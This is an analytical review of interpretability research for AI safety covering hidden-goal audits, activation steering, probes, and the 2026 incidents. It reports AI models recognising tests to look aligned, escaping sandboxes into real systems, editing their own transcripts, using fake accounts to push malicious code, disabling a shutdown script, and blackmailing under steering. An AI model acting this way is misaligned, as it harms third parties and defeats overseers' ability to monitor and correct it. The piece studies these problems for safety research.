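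Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its goal or training history. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that interpretability made the difference. The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents that revealed the goal. An SAE helped auditors find those documents. They could see which features were active in a suspicious answer and look up the training text that activated the same features most strongly. But Marks and colleagues found that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query,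 was a good baseline for this. Part of the audit was therefore document search, and if a model picked up a bad goal by accident, there might be no document that describes it.

The auditors didn't need a circuit either. They found features with the SAE and could name the goal without working out how those features made the model pursue it. Their game was also easier than Olah's, in which the auditor wasn't allowed to look at the network's mistakes.

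### Turning activations into sentences

A year later, a team at Anthropic tried a tool that could find the same planted goal without the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation $h$, and the other tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the team measures as

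$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average one, so guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The pair typically scores 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. The formula doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true or even readable. The preliminary training and an added penalty keep them in ordinary language.

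The team had auditing agents, which are AI models that investigate on their own, use this tool on the model with the planted goal. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools. They could succeed even when neither they nor the autoencoder had seen the data that caused the problem, which answers much of the document-search objection. But the test covered only one planted goal, and someone auditing an ordinary model can't assume there is anything to find.

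The tool also helped Anthropic diagnose a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the tool's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the team changed this to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed the clue to a set of faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Interpretability led engineers to a cause they could fix here, though the fault was fairly harmless.

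The descriptions can also be false. When a text mentions a historical dynasty, for instance, the tool may name a particular king whom the text doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The team therefore checked its case studies by other means, including steering, inspection of training data and attribution graphs. The graphs are the closest that circuits research came to these audits, and the team used them to confirm findings it had reached another way.

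One check tested how Claude plans a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", a text description of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" before it began the next line. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description therefore captured something that influenced the output, although the edit worked only about half the time.

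### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural audits rest on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. This assumption failed in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and measured a misalignment rate of 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests, rather than perfectly aligned, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

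Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. If the model's activations are $h_{\text{test}}$ on the prompt that suggests a test and $h_{\text{real}}$ on the other, the basic operation is

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The team repeated the alignment tests while subtracting the vector, and the measured misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent.

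This is probably the strongest example so far of interpretability researchers helping with a current safety problem. The usual tests had stopped giving meaningful results, and access to the model's activations made them partly informative again. Researchers would have struggled to achieve this by writing more convincing tests, because capable models are good at noticing small signs that a scenario is artificial.

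It's a much weaker example of understanding a mechanism, because the researchers didn't need to know how Claude recognises a test or how that recognition changes its decisions. SAEs, which came out of years of work on separating features into clean directions, did no better than the simple vector.

The 8 per cent figure isn't Claude's true rate of misbehaviour either. The true rate could be higher, because the vector removed only some of the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because subtracting the vector may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning and cause misbehaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

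The natural language autoencoders offer a second way to study the problem. In the audit of Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model seemed to suspect it was being tested but didn't write this. Nobody can check this against the model's real beliefs, but the signal varies as it should, appearing more often in tests than in real use and less often after researchers make a test more realistic.

### Detecting a known danger

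An auditor who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a detector. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives the probability

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is an activation, training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A probe can also use a handful of SAE features in place of the full activation. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two as detectors of prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

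The team expected the SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with access to everything in the activations might learn accidental patterns in its training examples, while using only a few meaningful features should make that less likely. The team trained its probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked for something like a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks and new innocent requests.

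The plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like the training examples but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations, so the SAE was probably discarding information that mattered for the task.

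Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. SAE features had revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before the main comparison, which may have helped the plain probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also uncover such accidental patterns. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a good alternative.

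A later experiment suggests one reason for the disappointment. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. For years, researchers had judged SAEs largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but this result suggests that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

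The same results are encouraging for detection. Linear probes take little compute and are already in use: OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. But probes need labelled examples, so they work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Spotting a harmful request is also easier than spotting a model's own deception. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" but miss a model that deceives strategically. SAEs need no labels, so they may still be useful for finding unknown problems.

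### Investigating real incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during security tests. Explaining these break-ins was more urgent for interpretability researchers than explaining planted goals. In July, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

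*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators worked mainly from text: about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board. This evidence was hard to rely on because the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts. METR found small successful changes in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words. He had earlier found the same in OpenAI's report.

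Investigators in the OpenAI case had no chance to try interpretability, so the case doesn't show that it fails in such investigations. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The argument for interpretability is also weaker than it looks, because a simpler safeguard might have been enough. OpenAI said its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time.

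Anthropic also found incidents involving its own models by searching text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three of the cases, and the fourth was in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and no further case of similar severity emerged. No published method for interpreting circuits could be applied by hand to anywhere near that many transcripts.

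In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about whether training had improved them or they had become more aware of being tested. The same doubt had made Sonnet 4.5's perfect score meaningless, and it is hard to resolve by reading what the model writes.

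Anthropic's early diagnosis described the models' conduct more than their mechanisms. In August, before Anthropic had finished its in-depth analysis, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the interpretability team has since invested significantly in investigating both sets of incidents, because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which details of its situation drove its decisions. This is a useful role for interpretability, but the best evidence of its value would be a case where a model's activations overturned the explanation investigators had drawn from the transcript.

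Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, investigators will need to look at activations more often, whether or not they can trace a circuit.

### Design, feedback and microscopes

The results closest to deliberate design are repairs to training data, such as fixing the mismatched translations that caused Opus 4.6 to switch languages. These repairs make training less dependent on trial and error, but engineers still choose a model's architecture and training methods without a theory of the mechanisms that will result.

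Feedback on a model's reasoning is harder to assess because, as Olah had warned, training against an interpretability tool can make the tool unreliable. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found training transcripts in which the model reasoned about how its work would be graded without writing this down. Developers can respond more safely to such a finding by fixing the task or the grading than by training against the model's internal reasoning. This gives the developers feedback, but it isn't the direct training signal that Olah described.

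Microscope AI has shown some scientific promise. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI predicts DNA and protein sequences well but that the patterns it finds often give people no biological insight, and he cited recent research as evidence that interpretability can help. But the safety plan was to use microscope AI as an alternative to agents, and developers have built agents anyway, as the 2026 incidents showed.

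### Is there usually a more direct method?

In August 2023, before most of these results, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Nanda's list of reasons for the research and rejected nearly all of them. He said he had deliberately overstated some claims so that readers could dispute specific points. His main objection was that interpretability was offered as one tool for many goals, when it would be better to work on each goal directly. He also argued that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact and predicted little with it, and that it might make AI more capable as well as safer.

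The evidence since then supports Segerie's central complaint fairly well. Plain probes beat SAE features at a task researchers could specify in advance, and document search was a good substitute for an SAE in the hidden-goal audit. Sonnet 4.5 is the best counterexample, because the direct method would have been to write tests the model couldn't recognise, which was very difficult. His complaint about prediction also looks a little too strong now. OpenAI's researchers used a bracket circuit to predict a model's mistakes, though only in a small model they had trained to be easy to read.

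Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie that it is a mistake to judge basic research by the uses anyone can list today, because scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that people find very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a good reason not to abandon interpretability just because its uses are unclear. But it applies to almost any basic research, so it doesn't help a funder decide whether interpretability deserves more money than the alternatives.

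*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related objection to judging interpretability by practical results. If its methods have to beat methods that take fewer resources on some metric, the work that survives will be whatever improves the metric, which may not produce understanding. The post counts natural language autoencoders as a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be invented. The warning is fair for a science in its early stages, but it isn't evidence that interpretability has already helped safety, which has to be judged by results.

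### Is a large model too complicated to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers are working at the wrong level. They expect more from studying a large AI model's overall patterns than from tracing its parts, because the model is a complex system with a huge number of weak interactions. Meteorologists likewise don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution.

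They also argue that any explanation of a leading model short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte. If it were complete, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. A short explanation will tend to omit unusual cases, where the dangers often lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its record, and they describe the returns as roughly nonexistent. Over about a decade, researchers were excited by pictures of what neurons respond to, maps of the important parts of an image, single neurons in the language model BERT, the multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla, and SAEs. Each ran into serious problems. One type of image map barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers, so it can't have shown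 much about what the network had learned. The BERT neurons seemed to have clear meanings until researchers tried a different set of sentences.

The best reply to the argument about size is that a useful explanation needn't be complete or fit in one person's head. Olah's comparison is to the Linux kernel, which no single programmer keeps entirely in mind. An auditor may also have a narrow question, such as whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and can ignore most of the terabytes. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because SAEs tend to miss rare features and ARC couldn't derive the error rate of a model with 432 parameters.

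As an alternative to tracing circuits, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to read or change behaviour. The successes on Claude also fit this approach better than the circuits programme. The vector that exposed Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour, for example, is the same sort of tool. Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimism about tracing a model's individual parts has held up well so far, but it would be wrong to extend it to all work on a model's internals.

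### Can an auditor rule out deception?

Nanda, who had taught many newcomers to the field, came to doubt its most famous use, finding deceptive AI. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. His doubt extends to methods that study only behaviour, so he isn't arguing that ordinary tests should replace interpretability.

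The main difficulty is showing that a model has no mechanism for deception. An auditor who finds one has learned something important, but an auditor who finds nothing may have missed it, as *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out. To be confident that none exists, the auditor would need to know how much of the model the search had covered and whether the unexplained part could contain one. Incomplete SAE dictionaries and backup components make both hard to know. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised him as believing that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

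*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* offers a reason for more hope. It accepts that someone could in principle hide deceptive behaviour in a network's weights so well that nobody could tell it from harmless randomness. But training produces only programs that a network can learn step by step, and these may be much easier to read than a deliberately encrypted program. This is a good answer to the claim that reliable detection is impossible in principle. Nanda's doubts, however, are mostly about what researchers can achieve in practice, and nobody has yet shown how to turn this argument into a method.

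An unreliable method can still be valuable if it fails in different cases from other methods. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of deceptive models and a probe misses 30 per cent. Only 3 per cent will escape both if the misses are independent, but the probe will add very little if it mostly misses the same models as the tests. A model's ability to recognise tests therefore strengthens the case for looking inside it, because, as Henry argues, changing its behaviour when watched doesn't obviously help a model evade someone who reads its activations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda similarly recommends interpretability as one part of a portfolio of safeguards, without treating either it or behavioural testing as the one reliable answer.

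### The results by route

The table splits auditing into four uses, since they have had different results.

| Route | What people expected | Best result | Role of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing for a hidden goal | Tools would reveal what a model had learned | Three of four teams found a planted goal, and AI agents later did so without its training data | None needed |
| Auditing a model that recognises tests | Checks before release would catch problems | Steering raised measured misalignment in Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to about 8 per cent | None; one steering vector |
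| Detecting a known danger | Tools would catch it reliably, without luck | Plain probes were nearly perfect at spotting harmful prompts | None; SAE features did worse |
| Explaining odd behaviour | People could see why a model acted as it did | Descriptions of activations helped explain Opus 4.6's language switches | Attribution graphs helped check some findings |
| Deliberate design | Engineers would build from understanding | Engineers traced a fault to bad training data | None needed |
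| Feedback on reasoning | Models would learn to be right for the right reasons | Closest example: an audit revealed unwritten reasoning about grading | None needed |
| Microscope AI | People would learn from models that never act | Some help in understanding biological models | No clear role in safety |

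## How have the leading groups changed their agendas and their stated reasons?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the joint agenda that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025. By the end of 2026, each had announced that his team was putting less effort into understanding networks completely and more into problems with current models.

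A research team may drop a plan because it isn't working, because something better has come up, because time seems short, or because the thing it studies has changed. Only some of these reasons count against reverse engineering, and the mix differs from group to group, so these announcements can't be treated as a verdict on circuits.

### Google DeepMind gives up on complete understanding

Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. Until then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been guided by the goal of completely reverse engineering networks, hoping this would eventually make AI safer. The team now wanted to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on concrete tasks.

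The team wrote that it was "disappointed by the amount of progress" in ambitious work, including its own. SAEs still made significant errors, and larger SAEs kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers disabled part of a model, other parts compensated (self-repair), which hid some of the effect. Models trained to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with ordinary ones. Newer models were also harder to analyse because they choose words partly at random, use outside tools and act over many turns. An explanation of their behaviour has to cover all of this, not just one pass through the network.

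The team was partly disappointed with how it had measured its work. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly improving how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Reconstruction improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. It learned much more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where they often did worse than simpler methods but were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. It then cut back its SAE research because the results didn't justify how much the field was investing.

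Even so, Google DeepMind gave more weight to the promise of the new approach than to the failures of the old one. Researchers had discussed for years whether models might behave differently when they recognised a test, but had hardly seen it before 2025. Now they could study it in a commercial model. They could also train a hidden goal into a model and check whether an auditor identified it correctly. More capable models created these opportunities, which would have been attractive even if circuits research had gone better.

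The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and it took seriously the chance that AGI would arrive in two to five. But it would have wanted frequent checks against reality even if AGI were 20 years away, because it doubted that long projects without milestones make much progress.

### Simple methods first

To choose a project, the team starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make AGI safe. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the goal. By this standard, lower SAE error was a poor measure, because the team couldn't connect it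 to any particular safety goal.

The team says researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Its example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, even though disabling the script looked like self-preservation, one of the behaviours safety researchers worry about most. When the researchers changed the prompt so that shutdown clearly took priority, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model. The explanation may not hold for every model, though, because Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

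The team was also wary of research on toy models and very small language models, including GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to leading models. It wanted such projects to have an especially convincing link to a safety goal. That standard would have been hard to meet for much of the research behind the canonical circuits, including the work on the addition network, the name circuit, and the attention-only models that provided the strongest evidence on induction heads.

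Google DeepMind acknowledged that its new programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability. The programme covers any use of a model's internals, even to control the model without explaining it, and any way of explaining its behaviour, even from text alone. Its successes therefore can't show that reverse engineering works. In reply to an imagined critic, the team conceded that it was, in a strictly technical sense, giving up on complete reverse engineering. The team still considered that work one bet among several, and couldn't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

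Later that month, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research area, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers. The label was loose enough to cover both Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a long-standing sceptic thanked Nanda for his openness, since "most people pivot quietly". The sceptic called the outcome entirely foreseeable and suggested that too much reverence for Olah had helped the approach dominate for years. The same person had left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, so this wasn't only hindsight.

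### Anthropic's target for 2027

Eight months before Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was much more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that recent results, especially on circuits, made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal whether a model tended to deceive people or seek power, and how users might get past its refusals. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problem, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

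Amodei's forecast was later than this goal. He would bet that, at the current pace, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both guesses were right, reliable diagnosis would come at least three years too late. He suggested that export controls on chips could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability, but even two full years wouldn't close the gap.

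Amodei is therefore less confident in the essay than its most quotable lines suggest. He asked for more researchers and money because he feared that interpretability would otherwise advance too slowly, though he thought partial progress would still help. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so this was perhaps 3 per cent of the total. The company had traced only a small number of circuits and expected there to be millions. He conceded that researchers who knew every circuit still wouldn't know from that alone how to reduce the risks.

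Amodei had reasons to promote the field as well as to assess it. He was recruiting for Anthropic's team, and he wrote that the company would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that over the past year the team had moved towards work it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aim had previously been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact.

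One reason was that models are becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning and a similar finding at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers will therefore need monitors that read activations directly, and need to know how far to trust them.

Another reason was the need to investigate attacks by AI agents, like those of 2026, and explain them to the public. Lindsey also wanted to predict how training would affect a model's behaviour more widely, because efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

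These reasons are mainly that models have become more capable and have caused trouble, which made other work more urgent. None of them depends on reverse engineering having failed. But the change does indicate that the old programme had not yet produced Amodei's scan. If it had, investigators could have used the scan to explain the attacks, and the team would have had less need for a new plan.

The new plan may still serve Amodei's target of using interpretability to reliably detect problems. A good monitor could detect problems without anyone tracing a circuit. Detecting them reliably is harder, since even Anthropic's natural language autoencoders sometimes produce false descriptions.

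Anthropic still does basic research. Lindsey's plan includes the science of how models think and how training generalises, though often at a higher level than individual circuits. Anthropic now says on its research page that its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models. The page lists recent studies of emotion concepts and of a "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts missing from its output. Anthropic also kept developing sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind had cut back its work on them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, included preliminary work on a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

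As recently as August 2026, some of the team's work was still reverse engineering in the old sense, which Anthropic was funding alongside very different work, such as investigating a cyberattack. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argued that even with a perfect list of a model's features, researchers might not be able to read its algorithm from the connections. Features communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two unrelated features can appear strongly connected just because their directions overlap. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer and measured how much each connection affected the output and whether the effect helped. If they can identify the useless connections in larger models, they may be able to delete them and leave only the real circuits.

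### Open Philanthropy and Redwood Research

In 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for rigorous explanations of small parts of networks. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals on technical AI safety, covered 21 research areas, starring the funder's favourites and holding some topics to a higher bar. It starred applications of white-box techniques, which use a model's internals, but required researchers to compare them with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. Applicants in this area therefore had to show that using a model's internals was useful, whereas a good explanation of a single neuron would have suited the 2021 call.

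The call's other priorities suggest that better models were a major reason for the change. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to find cases where AI agents competently pursued goals that their developers had tried to forbid. It was less interested in cases where a model was merely confused, because it expected those to disappear as models improved. Researchers had few competent violations to study in the language models of 2021. The demand for comparisons implies some caution about interpretability's record, but a funder might ask for them in any applied field.

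The call also starred control evaluations, in which one team acts on behalf of an AI trying to sabotage its developers and another designs safeguards to catch it. Researchers assume the model will attempt sabotage instead of investigating its goals. Redwood Research, which had once paid beginners to explain circuits in GPT-2 small, became best known for this approach.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who already had doubts about circuits in 2022, later described spending most of his time on "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement", assuming they had only a low budget for safety. His choice reflects a judgement about companies as much as about neural networks. If companies won't spend much on safety, control is attractive even to someone who expects reverse engineering to work eventually, because developers can use it before anyone understands the model. So disappointment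 probably contributed to Redwood's change, but it may not have been the main reason.

Redwood's thinking also influenced Google DeepMind, which named Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt among those who had argued for parts of its pragmatic approach before its own team accepted those ideas.

### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of sparsely connected models, defended ambitious interpretability in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), published four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. He stressed that the opinion was his own and not necessarily his team's.

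Gao argued that understanding a model can settle questions that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming. He compared this to debugging software. A programmer who makes a program print messages as it runs gets only a few clues at a time, and may piece together a misleading explanation. With a debugger, the programmer can see directly what the program is doing, and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

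He also expected AGI to be very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. The steering vector used on Sonnet 4.5 had a weakness in this respect. Nobody fully understood how the model recognised tests, so it was uncertain whether the same method would work on a later model.

Gao agreed with Google DeepMind that researchers need measurable goals, but thought ambitious work already had them. For example, researchers can write explanations of a model's features, use them to predict its activations, and see how much worse the model performs when the predictions replace the real activations. Every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests he could think of, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and make them harder over time. He acknowledged that this creates a bad incentive,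 because a circuit that passes a hard test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easy test.

As evidence of progress, Gao compared OpenAI's circuits with the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. The older circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao wrote that his team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He recognised that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI had trained its models to be readable and GPT-2 small was an ordinary model. He also admitted that neurons picked at random from the new models were much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

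Gao hoped to produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to use the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2. Sparse training might never work on leading models, but it could reveal patterns that make it possible to develop methods that need less computation. This approach is slow, given that models improve every few months. One supporter in the comments thought it might still work in time, partly because AI could do much of the research.

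Another commenter doubted that the goal made sense. No one can hold every detail of a large model in mind, so the commenter considered a researcher who only has to answer one question about it, given plenty of time. To be certain of the answer, the researcher would have to understand the whole network, because any other part might overturn it. If a strong but uncertain argument is enough, the commenter didn't see why anyone should call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

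The best reply is that some partial explanations may be much harder to game than others. Gao's supporter thought someone who understands where bad behaviour comes from could fix the cause, instead of selecting models that only score well on a tool. That is a good reason to want deeper understanding, but no ambitious method has yet worked well enough on a leading model for anyone to test the idea.

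### Does asking for results discourage science?

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo used his 2023 defence of basic research to object to the pragmatic approach. He argued that researchers make fewer important discoveries if they have to plan for results within ten years, a requirement that Newton and Darwin could hardly have met. He also feared that pragmatic projects might shift from making models safer to producing evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders.

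Rohin Shah, who had reviewed the Circuits articles in 2021, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the kind of incremental work that Ngo distrusted. He thought such work could substantially reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. Ngo was much less sure that it did more good than harm. Their disagreement is mainly about how much partial measures can achieve, so finding more circuits wouldn't resolve it.

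Google DeepMind accepted part of the objection. Members of its team disagreed about how much purely curiosity-driven research to do, and the team wanted some of the field to keep doing it. But the team suspected that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it. It recommended exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would test whether the insight was real.

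The team's favourite success came about differently. By Google DeepMind's account, the work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check, but not as a guide during research. Researchers on a project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before then.

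This supports Ngo's case for curiosity, but not necessarily for curiosity about small models. Lindsey's team was among the first to examine a new leading model and had access to private training data, so it was likely to find something interesting. Google DeepMind warned that most researchers don't have these advantages.

The 2026 critique *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes two ways to judge interpretability research, by what researchers have learned about how a model works or by whether they have improved a safety measure. A team can try to use both, but the critic expects the second to dominate because its results are easier to recognise. The critic would rather researchers commit openly to one goal or the other.

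Google DeepMind had a partial answer to the critic's worry, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers might try to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving someone, which they can't do well without learning something about the model. But the team also expected most useful contributions from studying today's models to be new methods, and wanted researchers to compare these with simpler alternatives. The critic's worry applies most strongly to these comparisons, since a project could reveal an important mechanism and still look like a failure because a simple probe scored higher.

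Induction heads are an awkward example for both sides. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits their discovery with helping researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. Ngo had this kind of unexpected benefit in mind, and a safety proxy task would probably have missed it, but it made AI more capable rather than safer. Another commenter raised the same problem with Ngo's argument, pointing out that curiosity had helped create the dangers safety researchers now face. Ngo replied that AI researchers had set aside the attempt to understand intelligence when they turned to scaling up deep learning.

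*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp is right about something important but misses something. It credits the pragmatic side with keeping research tied to what models do.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Most of these changes were based on the assumption that superposition makes neurons hard to interpret. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption was largely mistaken. He worked on the original curve detectors at OpenAI and has since joined the interpretability company Goodfire.

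He thinks he and other researchers misread the early evidence, such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his view, the network's architecture overloaded its later layers, and weak tools made them look even more confusing. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. In a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he considers 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

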